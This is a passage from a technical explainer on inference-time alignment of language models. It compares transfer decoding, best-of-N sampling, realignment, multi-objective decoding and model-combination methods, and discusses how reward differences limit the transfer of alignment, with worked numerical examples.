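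### Best-of-N with the same budget

Generating one 128-token answer with transfer takes as many tokens as generating 635 responses from the baseline model for best-of-N. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 635 is on average 3.1 standard deviations above the baseline model's mean. The KL divergence of its distribution from the baseline model's is at most 5.5 nats, however long the response. Best-of-N requires half as many scores as transfer, and its responses don't depend on one another, so a user with enough hardware can generate them all at once.

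The paper treats best-of-N as an "oracle", a standard for decoding methods to approach. According to the caption of its opening chart, transfer reduces the gap to best-of-N, which implies that best-of-N still scored higher. The caption doesn't give N, so it isn't clear which method used more compute.

An example shows when each method works better. Suppose each token in a 128-token answer is either a plain word or a technical one, the baseline model gives each option a probability of 50%, and the reward is the number of plain words. Ordinary sampling gives 64 plain words on average.

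At each position, transfer runs one rollout for each of the two words and picks the word whose rollout scores higher. At the first position, the plain word is worth one point more, but the difference between the two rollouts has a standard deviation of about eight points, so the program picks the plain word only 55% of the time. Its choices improve as the remaining text gets shorter, and the finished answer has about 76 plain words. The same number of tokens is enough to generate 127 complete answers, the best of which has about 79 plain words.

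With four rollouts for each word, transfer reaches about 86 plain words, while the best of 508 answers, which takes the same compute, has about 81. Best-of-N improves slowly because very good complete answers are rare. Transfer can build an answer that the baseline model would almost never write in one attempt, but only if its value estimates are accurate enough. The published algorithm runs only one rollout per candidate, so it may use too little compute on accuracy and too much on repeating the process at every token.

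The same compute as indirect transfer could instead be used to draw 635 responses from the baseline model and pick one with probability proportional to its importance weight. If the reward gap divided by β is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the earlier bound puts the result within about 0.08 nats of the target model. The bound is much weaker for larger gaps, but indirect transfer has no comparable guarantee.

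### Measured running times

Chakraborty and colleagues ran their experiments on two Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics cards. They acknowledge that transfer takes longer than ARGS but don't give running times. Measurements of the simpler methods allow a rough estimate.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, timed several decoding methods on 100 HH-RLHF prompts, with responses of up to 150 tokens. They used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model of the same size. ARGS took 211.6 minutes and best-of-64 took 200.7, or about two minutes per response.

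Transfer with k = 10 would generate up to 111,750 rollout tokens for a 150-token answer, nearly twelve times as many as best-of-64. At the same generation speed, one answer would take about 23 minutes, and all 100 would take 39 hours. It could take longer, because ten parallel rollouts use the hardware less efficiently than 64 and the reward model has many more texts to score.

Running times vary greatly between implementations. Wang and colleagues report an average of 14 seconds per prompt for ARGS, about a ninth of what Lin and Zhang measured. The ratio of generated tokens is a better guide to the relative compute two methods need than running times taken from different studies.

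Lin and Zhang also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the responses. The unguided eight-billion-parameter model averaged 8.03, ARGS 8.12 and best-of-64 8.67. Best-of-64 therefore improved the average about seven times as much as ARGS did, in almost the same time. With a three-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, the two were nearly equal, at 8.11 for best-of-64 and 8.09 for ARGS. Any method that needs more compute should therefore be compared with best-of-N, though these results don't show that transfer would lose to it, because they concern ARGS, which scores unfinished text.

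Increasing N can make answers worse. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Lin and Zhang found that accuracy rose and then fell as N increased to 48, while the reward kept rising. The highest-scoring of 635 responses could therefore be a worse answer than one chosen from fewer responses. Transfer may have the same problem because it optimizes just as strongly for a high reward.

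### Reducing the cost

Chakraborty and colleagues suggest replacing the rollouts with a small trained network that predicts token values, as controlled decoding does. For direct transfer, the network would learn from the baseline model's responses and their scores. Generating ten 128-token responses to each of 10,000 prompts would take 12.8 million tokens. Full rollouts use that many tokens for about 157 answers, so a hospital that writes instructions for hundreds of patients would soon save more tokens than it used to generate the training data.

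The hospital would have to train a new network for each target reward and each baseline model, and the network has to be accurate on unfinished text. Wang and colleagues saw no improvement in two Llama setups, which suggests that this can fail. They also trained the network on the language model's internal representations, which a user can't get from an interface that returns only text.

The program can also choose blocks of text instead of single tokens. If it samples ten blocks of 16 tokens at a time, completes the answer from each and keeps the best block, it makes eight choices for a 128-token answer instead of 128. It generates 5,760 tokens, or 45 times the length of the answer. This makes it practical to run several rollouts after each block, but the program can no longer correct a poor word in the middle of a block.

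## Building a target from several aligned models

Most of the cost of transfer comes from rollouts. A program can often do without them if the target reward combines rewards to which developers have already aligned models, because each aligned model carries its own implicit reward. If a model π₁ is optimal for the reward r₁ with penalty strength β, then

π₁(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ∝ exp(r₁(x, y)/β)

Raising this ratio to a power multiplies the reward by that power, and multiplying two ratios adds their rewards. The table lists the resulting target models before normalisation, all with the same β.

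| Target reward | Distribution of the target model |
|---|---|
| λr₁ | π_ref^(1−λ) · π₁^λ |
| w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1 | π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ |
| ωr₁ + r₂, when no model is aligned to r₂ | π_ref^(1−ω) · π₁^ω · exp(r₂/β) |
| r₁, but starting from another model π′ | π′ · π₁/π_ref |

These formulas are exact for whole responses. Most practical methods apply them to one token at a time, which introduces an error.

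### Making an alignment stronger or weaker

Multiplying a reward by λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this to imitate models trained with other penalty strengths. Their program runs the aligned model and the reference model side by side and combines their logits, the scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities:

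λ × (aligned logits) + (1 − λ) × (reference logits)

The program reproduces the reference model when λ = 0 and the aligned model when λ = 1. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the alignment, and values above 1 strengthen it beyond what the developer trained.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the developer trained the baseline model with β = 0.5. Setting λ = 2 imitates β = 0.25, for which the exact probabilities are 2.9%, 95.9% and 1.2%. If B and C both begin with "Take" and A does not, the token rule gives A 4.1% instead of 2.9%. The rule omits a factor that the exact probability of each token includes, the average of (π₁/π_ref)^λ over the reference model's continuations. This factor is 1 after A's first token and 1.42 after "Take", because alignment also changed the choice between B and C.

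With β and α both at 0.1, direct transfer with a perfectly aligned baseline model has roughly the same target distribution as realignment with λ = 2. Realignment needs only two model runs per token and no rollouts. However, it amplifies whatever the model learned in training, including its mistakes, while direct transfer checks each continuation against the target reward.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on summaries of Reddit posts. They aligned a T5-Large model with a penalty of β = 0.1, used realignment to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained separate models at those penalties for comparison. PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. Realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both did better with a penalty weaker than 0.1.

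Setting λ too high damages the text. In another test, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. At λ = 0.011 it invented arguments, and at λ = 2 it rewrote the list faithfully. At λ = 5 it copied the input word for word and added stray characters.

As λ grows, the ranking of tokens comes to depend only on the log-ratio of aligned to reference probability. Berdoz and colleagues rank tokens by this log-ratio, but only among tokens whose probability under the aligned model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With one Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts, this raised the average reward from 0.68 under ordinary greedy decoding to 2.21, and its responses won 86% of comparisons scored by a reward model. On HH-RLHF the win rate was only 60% to 63%. The results suggest that much of the damage at large λ comes from implausible tokens, which a probability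 cutoff can exclude.

Running two models doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues suggest using realignment to find a good penalty strength, then training one model at that strength. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to do this by training the model to imitate the combined distribution.

### Weighting several rewards

Suppose the hospital has one model aligned to helpfulness and another aligned to plain language, both trained from the same reference model with the same β. It wants the optimum for w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, with weights that add up to 1. Splitting the reference model's probability between the two factors gives

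π_ref exp[(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β] = [π_ref exp(r₁/β)]^w₁ · [π_ref exp(r₂/β)]^w₂ ∝ π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂

The reference model cancels, so the program only has to run the two aligned models. The same steps work for any number of rewards. If the developers used different penalty strengths β₁ and β₂, the exponents become w₁β₁/β and w₂β₂/β. If these don't add up to 1, the reference model stays in the formula, with an exponent of 1 minus their sum.

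Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply this product to each token and call the method multi-objective decoding. It takes a weighted average of the models' logits and picks the highest-scoring token.

For example, suppose the hospital's text so far is "Before meals," and each reward has a weight of 0.5.

| Next token | Helpful model | Plain model | √(product) | Token rule | Agreement afterwards | Exact target |
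|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "administer" | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.166 | 23% | 0.9 | 36% |
| "take" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 55% | 0.3 | 29% |
| "have" | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.166 | 23% | 0.9 | 36% |

The token rule picks "take", although neither model ranks it first, because a product favours tokens that are likely under both models. The rule would pick "administer" only if the helpfulness weight exceeded 0.87.

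The exact probability also depends on the rest of the response. Besides the square root, it includes a second factor, Σ √[π₁(τ|s, z) π₂(τ|s, z)], summed over all continuations τ. This factor, shown in the column headed "Agreement afterwards", is 1 if the two models continue identically and 0 if they have no continuation in common. In the example, the helpful model follows "take" with long explanations and the plain model follows it with short commands, so few continuations are likely under both, and the exact target ranks "take" last. The token rule ignores later disagreements, and its error can grow with the length of the response because each one lowers the factor further.

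Shi and colleagues justify taking the best token at each step, instead of sampling, by changing the objective. They look for the response with the highest reference probability among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. The most probable response under the product solves this problem if the threshold equals its own reward, because any response with at least that reward and a higher reference probability would be even more probable under the product. But picking the best token at each step might not find the most probable response, and they acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality.

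The paper also bounds the loss from imperfect training. Suppose each model's log-probability for every response is within L of the true optimum's, and the KL divergence from the reference model to each trained or optimal model is at most C. For whole responses, the product then falls short of the best possible objective by at most 2 exp(C) · L. The formula needs an extra factor of β, because multiplying all rewards and β by ten leaves the models unchanged but makes the shortfall ten times as large. The bound also grows exponentially with C. With L = 0.1 and the β factor left out, it is 0.33 for C = 0.5 and about 30 for C = 5.

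### Results with two and three models

Multi-objective decoding with Llama-2-7B models aligned to summary quality and to faithfulness generally achieved better trade-offs than a model retrained on the weighted sum of the two rewards. In a test with dialogue models, retraining balanced harmlessness and humour better but required much more compute.

Shi and colleagues also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one aligned for safety and the other for general quality. The models' weights below are listed in that order.

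| Model or combination | General reasoning | School mathematics | Toxic output | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.68 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Weights 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.74 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 21.95 |
| Weights 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 52.96 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.12 |

The last combination improves on the coding model in every column, including a 33% gain in mathematics, though both chat models are better at mathematics on their own. The combination with nearly equal weights is worse at coding than any of the three models, so a weighted average of logits doesn't always perform between the levels of the models it combines. The theory doesn't strictly apply here, because the models have different sizes and the coding model was trained by supervised fine-tuning.

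A user can avoid the token-level error by drawing complete responses from one model and selecting among them. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues do this and also learn the weights from a small set of prompts with known correct answers or true rewards. Their analysis explains why a user should choose dissimilar models. For yes-or-no questions with normally distributed scores of equal reliability, m models whose errors have correlation η are equivalent to m/[1 + η(m − 1)] independent ones. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent models, and adding more cannot raise this above 2.

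### Averaging the models' parameters

Multi-objective decoding runs every model for each token. *Rewarded soups* (2023) describes a method that needs less computation, which averages the models' parameters, the numbers inside the neural networks, to produce a single model. Running this model takes no more computation than running any one of the originals. The original models must have the same architecture and start from the same initial parameters, while multi-objective decoding only requires them to share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens.

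Averaging parameters is equivalent to averaging logits if the models differ only in a linear final layer. In general it isn't, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, an attention layer multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, so reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But averaging the original model with the altered one sets the queries and keys to zero. Models fine-tuned from a common starting point are unlikely to differ this much, which is why averaging their parameters often works.

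Shi and colleagues prove that, for some rewards and networks, no average of the parameters gives the optimal model for the weighted sum. In their test with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, multi-objective decoding achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter averaging, though this percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward models' scales. Liu and colleagues also found that averaging parameters could realign a model, but with some loss of performance.

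### Adding a reward when the old one is unknown

If no model is aligned to the new reward, the program needs a value estimate for that reward, but it still doesn't need the old one. Li, Tang and colleagues developed this idea in *Residual Q-Learning* for agents, such as robots, that have learned to imitate people when nobody has written down the reward behind the behaviour. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) describes the general problem, in which an agent is optimal for an unknown reward r and a user wants it to be optimal for ωr + r_R. Here r_R is an additional, known reward and ω is the weight on the old one.

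The method learns only the residual value, Q_R, which is the value of an action under the combined reward minus ω times its value under the old reward. Subtracting one value equation from the other cancels r, and the agent's action probabilities take its place. For a language model with ω = 1 and an unchanged β, the result is

Q_R(s, z) = β log E[exp(r_R/β)]

where the average runs over the baseline model's rollouts after z. The new token probabilities are proportional to π_BL(z|s) exp(Q_R/β). This is the exact form of adding a reward, which direct transfer approximates with a plain average. Training a network to predict Q_R would replace the rollouts during generation.

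The weight ω lets the user choose any point between adding a reward and replacing one. For whole responses, the program multiplies π_ref^(1−ω) · π_BL^ω by exp(r_R/β). The A, B, C example with β = 0.5 gives:

| Weight on helpfulness, ω | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Average plainness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 75% | 18% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 53% | 35% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 0.29 | 0.68 |

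Values of ω other than 1 require the reference model. The agents in the robotics papers have no reference model, because their training rewards randomness instead of closeness to a given model.

Sometimes the user can't write down the new reward either. In *MEReQ* (2024), a person watches the agent and intervenes when it acts wrongly. The method infers the residual reward from these interventions and uses it to adjust the agent's behaviour. In a hospital, the closest equivalent would be nurses' corrections to draft instructions.

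### Applying an alignment to another base model

The ratio π₁/π_ref describes what alignment changed, so we can apply it to a model that has not been through that training. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the ratio from a pair of small models to steer a large one, a method called emulated fine-tuning. For example, it adds the difference in log-probabilities between the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat and base models to the log-probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter base model.

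One example in the paper uses the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The numbers below are invented, but the models' strengths and weaknesses come from the paper.

| Answer | Small base | Small chat | Ratio | Large base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 84% |
| Beijing | 0.20 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 4% |

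The small chat model has learned to answer with a place but can't reliably pick the right one. The large base model ranks the right place above other places but often continues with the year instead. Multiplying the ratio by the large model's probabilities gives the correct answer most of the time.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three model families, with 256 prompts from each of two datasets and GPT-4 as the judge. A large base model steered by a small pair achieved nearly 70% of a large fine-tuned model's improvement in factual accuracy over a small one. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the fine-tuned model. For the hospital, this suggests that steering with a small aligned model can transfer its style to a larger base model, but won't make the larger model as helpful as a large model with its own alignment training.

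Emulated fine-tuning needs one run of the large model and two of the small ones per token, so it adds little computation if the small models are much smaller. The small chat model can also propose several tokens for the combined system to check at once, which made sampling up to about 2.5 times faster without changing the output distribution. Like realignment, emulated fine-tuning normalises at each token, so it only approximates the response-level formula.

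*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) uses the same rule on logits. The large model can come from a different family than the two small ones, but all three must share a vocabulary because the method adds their logits token by token. The method did better than the small tuned model alone in every test except one on toxic output, where the difference was 0.1 percentage points.

### Models with different vocabularies

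Models from different families often split the same word differently, which makes it impossible to add their logits directly. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, address this for models that became less safe when a developer fine-tuned them for medicine, finance or mathematics. A small aligned model, called the anchor, guides the start of each response:

1. The program converts the anchor's 50 most likely next tokens into text and then into tokens of the specialist model. By default, it drops any that become more than one token, which happens to about 12% of them when the model families differ.
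2. It averages the two models' probabilities for the remaining tokens.
3. It keeps the three best first tokens and extends each with the averaged probabilities, usually to six tokens in all.
4. The specialist model finishes all three responses by itself, and a small language model picks the least harmful.

The program uses the anchor's probabilities rather than a ratio that isolates what alignment changed, so it differs from emulated fine-tuning. It also averages probabilities instead of multiplying them, so its result isn't the optimum for a weighted sum of rewards. In the "Before meals," example, averaging gives 30%, 40% and 30%, so tokens that only one model favours get more probability than they would under the product.

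Across five specialist and base models, the average share of harmful requests refused rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench, a standard set of such requests, and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench. On WildJailbreak, which uses longer and more elaborate requests, the average rose by only 1.5 points to 21.0%, and for the finance model it fell by 9.5 points. The models also refused more harmless requests. With Llama-3.1-8B, refusals on XSTest, which tests for this problem, rose from 5.6% to 40.0%.

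A simpler method, forcing every answer of Llama-3.1-8B to begin with a fixed safe opening, led to 97.7% refusals on AdvBench, against 94.4% for ALIGNBEAM, and only slightly more refusals of harmless requests. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the anchor's alignment. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the anchor with its unaligned version, the model still refused 25% to 52% of harmful requests, and the aligned version added about 25 points.

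Keeping three candidates makes generation about five times slower, and keeping one makes it about twice as slow. With one candidate, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on tests of mathematics and medicine. The medical result is weak evidence, because that model answered only 13.1% of the questions correctly to begin with.

*Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) describes a method for combining such models throughout a response. The method searches for combinations of tokens, one from each vocabulary, that are consistent with the same text. A model may add no token at a given step, since one model's token can cover more text than another's.

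### Choosing among models with unrelated rewards

If the target reward is not a combination of the rewards behind the available models, or if those rewards are unknown, the program has to score continuations with the target reward again. It can still benefit from having several models. Generalised policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017 for reinforcement-learning agents, considers which policy would finish the task best after each possible action.

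For text, the program estimates each candidate token's value under each model, which is the expected target reward if that model writes the rest. It picks the token with the highest value under any model, then repeats this at the next position. With only one model, this is direct transfer with a very small α.

If the values are exact, the expected target reward is at least as high as that of the best single model. Suppose that at some position, the best model for finishing the text would achieve an expected reward of V. V is an average of the values of that model's possible next tokens, so at least one token has a value of V or more. The program picks a token at least that good, so some model can still achieve an expected reward of at least V from there. The best available expected reward therefore never falls, and at the end of the response it equals the reward obtained.

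The result can be much better than any single model if different models are good at different parts of the response. But estimation errors weaken the guarantee. If each value estimate may be off by up to ε, each choice can lose up to 2ε. For a 128-token answer and ε = 0.01, the losses could add up to 2.56, which exceeds the range of a reward between 0 and 1.

Estimating the values takes less computation when the target reward is a weighted sum of known components, even if the weights change. The user can train a network for each language model to predict the expected score on each component. The value for any set of weights is then the weighted sum of these predictions. ArmoRM's 19 objectives could serve as the components.

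### Collab

Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Collab*, apply a similar idea to language models. The lead researcher also led the work on Transfer Q*. At each position, every model j proposes its ten most likely tokens, and the program scores each token z by

J_j(s, z) = Q_j(s, z) − α KL(π_j(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

Q_j is the expected target reward if model j continues after z. The penalty depends on how far the model's next-token distribution is from the reference model's, so it is the same for all ten of that model's tokens. The program adds the highest-scoring token across all models to the text, and all models continue from there.

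Collab values each token only under the model that proposed it, while generalised policy improvement values it under every model. Suppose the target reward gives 1 point for a correct dose and 1.1 points for a plainly worded warning. The first model always gets the dose right but words the warning badly, and the second does the reverse. If neither model proposes the other's dose and their penalties are equal, Collab values the correct dose at 1 and the wrong dose at 1.1, so it writes the wrong dose. Generalised policy improvement also values the correct dose with the second model continuing from it, which gives 2.1, so it writes the correct dose.

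An ideal method would also account for later switches between models in the same response. Chakraborty and colleagues note that computing this is infeasible for language models, and call their rule a "crude proxy" for it.

Their theorem bounds the difference in expected target reward between the best model for the target and Collab, after any given token:

gap ≤ min over j of [δ_j + α KL(π_j ‖ π_ref)] + β KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_ref)

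δ_j is the largest difference between the target reward and the reward of model j over all possible continuations. The last term compares whole continuations written by the optimal target model and by the reference model. The bound is smallest when at least one model in the pool has a reward close to the target.

The proof has two weaknesses. It changes from the target reward to model j's reward and back, and each change can lose up to δ_j, so the argument supports a bound of 2δ_j, not δ_j. It also assumes that Collab's score J is at least as high as every single model's, which isn't always true. For example, suppose the reference model gives two options for the last token equal probability, and one available model is identical to the reference model. That model has no penalty, but a program that always picks the better token has a KL divergence of log 2 from the reference model, so its penalty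 is about 0.69α. The argument for generalised policy improvement avoids this problem only if the program ranks tokens by value alone. With penalties, each choice can lose some value, and these losses can add up over a response.

The experiments covered seven setups using four pairs of models. All had α = 1 and a Mistral-7B reward model as the target. The first four setups used prompts from Nectar and the last three from HH-RLHF. Each model on its own decoded with Transfer Q*, so the comparison shows what a second model adds to transfer. GPT-4 scored the responses, and the table gives the share of prompts on which Collab won or tied.

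| First model | Second model | Against first | Against second | Against best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-α | Starling | 70.78% | 67.41% | 68.54% |
| Zephyr-α | Zephyr-β | 71.89% | 63.56% | 69.24% |
| Zephyr-Qwen-2 | Dolphin-Qwen-2 | 69.38% | 55.10% | 61.22% |
| Dolphin-Mistral | Starling | 60.00% | 65.00% | 66.32% |
| Zephyr-α | Starling | 57.14% | 58.69% | 50.00% |
| Dolphin-Mistral | Starling | 64.28% | 61.05% | 73.75% |
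| Zephyr-Qwen-2 | Dolphin-Qwen-2 | 59.42% | 71.92% | 65.00% |

As in the tests of Transfer Q*, counting ties as successes makes these rates hard to interpret. Collab's 50% rate against best-of-N means that it lost on half the prompts and won on at most half. The paper describes a sample of 300 prompts, but only four of the 21 percentages are possible with exactly 300 comparisons. All three rates in the first row are possible with 89, 178 or 267 comparisons. With 89, the margin of error would be about ten points.

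Collab had the highest average reward in every charted setup, by a factor of up to 1.56. If this factor refers to the charts' normalised scores, the other method achieved about 64% of Collab's gain over the minimum. In a separate test, switching between two similar models did poorly, while adding more dissimilar models raised the reward. That fits the theory, but a pairing of two versions of Zephyr won or tied against a single model 71.89% of the time, one of the highest rates.

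With two models and ten candidates each, Collab runs at least 20 rollouts for every token. A 128-token answer requires about 163,000 rollout tokens, twice as many as direct transfer and enough for 1,270 complete responses. The description of the best-of-N test doesn't give N, so it's unclear whether Collab would beat best-of-N with the same computation.

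## How different the two rewards may be

Transfer from a single model, like Collab, generally works best when the baseline reward is close to the target reward. Chakraborty and colleagues compare the two rewards by plotting the distribution of each one's scores, but even a reward and its exact opposite have the same distribution if the scores are symmetric around zero. A useful comparison therefore has to pair the two rewards' scores for each response.

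### Differences that do not matter

Suppose the baseline reward is a rescaled and shifted version of the target reward:

r_BL(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + c(x), with a > 0

If the baseline reward is a r(x, y) + c(x), where r is the target reward and a > 0, normalisation removes c(x). The baseline model is then proportional to π_ref exp(a r/β_BL), which is the target model for β = β_BL/a. With a = 2 and β_BL = 0.2, for example, the baseline model is the target model for β = 0.1. The term c(x) can differ between prompts, so one reward may score every answer to an easy question five points higher than the other.

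At a fixed β, the rewards r and r_BL give the same optimum from the same reference model if and only if they differ by a constant for each prompt, over the responses that model can produce. Dividing the formula for one optimum by the formula for the other shows that exp[(r − r_BL)/β] must be the same for all of those responses.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves a more general result for agents that receive a reward at every step. When training also rewards randomness, two kinds of change to the reward leave the optimal behaviour the same. The first moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. It has no effect on text generation, where each token has only one outcome. The second, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each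 step from state s to state s′, where γ discounts later rewards and Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end. With γ = 1, the intermediate terms cancel over a response and leave −Φ(prompt), again a constant for each prompt.

Shaping comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They trace some well-known "bugs" in reward design to bonuses that don't have the form of shaping. For example, a developer might add 0.1 for every sentence without jargon. Ten plain sentences then earn 1.0 and three earn 0.3, so the bonus favours long answers. They also prove that, apart from rescaling, any change other than shaping can make the resulting behaviour suboptimal in some task.

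Two rewards can rank all responses identically and still lead to different target models. In the A, B, C example, raising B's target reward from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the order unchanged, but the target model's probabilities change from 18%, 29% and 53% to 13%, 48% and 39%. Skalse and colleagues show that preference data from judges who never make mistakes reveal only the order of the responses. If judges make more mistakes when two responses are close in value, the error rate also indicates how far apart their values are.

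### The cost of leaving the baseline model uncorrected

The KL-penalised objective for the target reward is

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

By the formula for the target model, r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r. Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β log Z_r − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

The second term is zero for the target model, so the loss from using the baseline model instead is exactly

J(π_r) − J(π_BL) = β KL(π_BL ‖ π_r)

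This holds no matter how the developer trained the baseline model. In the A, B, C example, the divergence is 0.58 and β is 0.5, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29. Computing the objective directly gives the same loss, because the objective is 0.51 for the target model and 0.22 for the baseline model.

The target model doesn't exist, so a bound that depends only on the rewards is also useful. Write g for the reward gap, r − r_BL, and suppose that the baseline model is optimal for its own reward at the same β. It then does at least as well as the target model on the baseline objective:

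E_r[r_BL] − β KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) ≤ E_BL[r_BL] − β KL(π_BL ‖ π_ref)

Here E_r and E_BL are averages over the target and baseline models' responses. Replacing r_BL with r − g and rearranging gives

loss ≤ E_r[g] − E_BL[g] ≤ max g − min g

In the example, the difference in averages is 0.69. The gap runs from −0.5 for B to 1 for C, so its range is 1.5. Adding a constant to either reward would change the largest absolute difference δ_j in the bound for Collab, but not the range.

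For small gaps, the range overstates the loss considerably. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives a second bound of (range)²/(8β). With β = 0.5 and a range of 0.2, this bound is 0.01. If the gap is normally distributed under the baseline model, the loss is exactly the gap's variance divided by 2β.

The same argument extends the gap bound for direct transfer to a baseline model with a different reward. The original proof used the fact that the baseline model does at least as well on J as ρ*, the model that always gives the best response. With a different baseline reward, only the target model is sure to do so, and the baseline model falls short of the target model by the loss. The bound becomes

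gap(x) ≤ β KL(ρ* ‖ π_ref) + loss − α h(x) ≤ β KL(ρ* ‖ π_ref) + (max g − min g) − α h(x)

The part of the proof that gives −α h(x) doesn't depend on the baseline reward. In the example, ρ* always outputs C, so the first term is 0.80. Without guided decoding, the bound is 1.09 with the exact loss and 2.30 with the range, although the baseline model is only 0.55 below the best reward. The range can be even larger for real text, because it covers every possible string of tokens, and the two reward models may give gibberish very different scores.

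### Measuring the distance between rewards

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is a measure by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first puts each reward into a standard form that removes any shaping. For rewards on whole responses, the corresponding step is to subtract the average reward for the prompt. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two results and converts it into a distance:

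D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if their correlation is 1, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Rewards with different numerical scores can have a distance of 0, which makes EPIC a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this property is suitable for identifying equivalent rewards.

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal for the wrong reward falls short on the right one by at most

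16 K ‖r‖₂ D/(1 − γ)

where ‖r‖₂ measures the size of the right reward. K is a number large enough that neither optimal agent takes any step more than K times as often as that step occurs in the comparison data. If an optimal agent always takes a step that occurs once in a million cases in the data, K is at least a million. The bound also requires γ below 1, while text generation normally has no discounting, so it gives no finite guarantee there.

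The dependence on K reflects a real problem, because the correlation between two rewards depends on which model's responses the user compares. In the A, B, C example, the correlation between helpfulness and plainness is 0.25 on the reference model's responses and 0.38 on the baseline model's, but −0.29 on the target model's. The target model often writes C, the response on which the two rewards differ most.

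Disagreement can be even harder to detect. Suppose two rewards give identical scores, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except on one response in a thousand. The baseline reward scores these rare responses 4 and the target reward scores them −4. The correlation is still 0.97, and a sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of showing perfect agreement. But best-of-1,000 with the baseline reward would pick a response they disagree on about 60% of the time.

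*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's standard form requires learned rewards to score cases outside their training data, where the scores are inaccurate. An equivalent test for text would have a reward model score an unfinished answer followed by an unrelated one.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of measures with stronger guarantees. A STARC measure removes shaping and the redistribution of reward between outcomes, divides each resulting reward by its size, and computes the distance between the two. For A, B and C, one version subtracts the reference model's average reward, scales each list of three numbers to length 1, and takes the ordinary distance between the lists. The distance is 1.40, on a scale from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones.

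Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other. The upper bound covers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones, which matters because training rarely reaches the optimum. Any other measure that gives both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. They also show that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of loss, and in their experiments STARC tracks the worst-case loss more closely.

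The A, B, C calculation counts each response equally, however rarely a model writes it. Nobody can do this for all possible texts, and a sampled version weights responses by their frequency, so the constants in the guarantee can become very large when important responses are rare. EPIC and STARC also ignore the scale of a reward, although at a fixed β a reward of 2r produces a more strongly aligned model than r. Either measure can help a user reject a baseline model, but a small distance on ordinary text isn't enough to accept one.

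### Coverage of the responses the target reward favours

Even when the rewards are known exactly, transfer can fail because the baseline model rarely writes the responses the user wants. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient. For a sampling model π_s and a comparison model π* that does well on the desired reward, it is

C = E_π*[π*(y|x)/π_s(y|x)]

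The coefficient is 1 if the two models are identical and grows when π* gives high probability to responses that π_s rarely produces. When π* is the target model, the coefficient is the reciprocal of the effective fraction used for importance weights. In the A, B, C example, the coefficient is 4.4 when sampling from the baseline model and 1.7 when sampling from the reference model.

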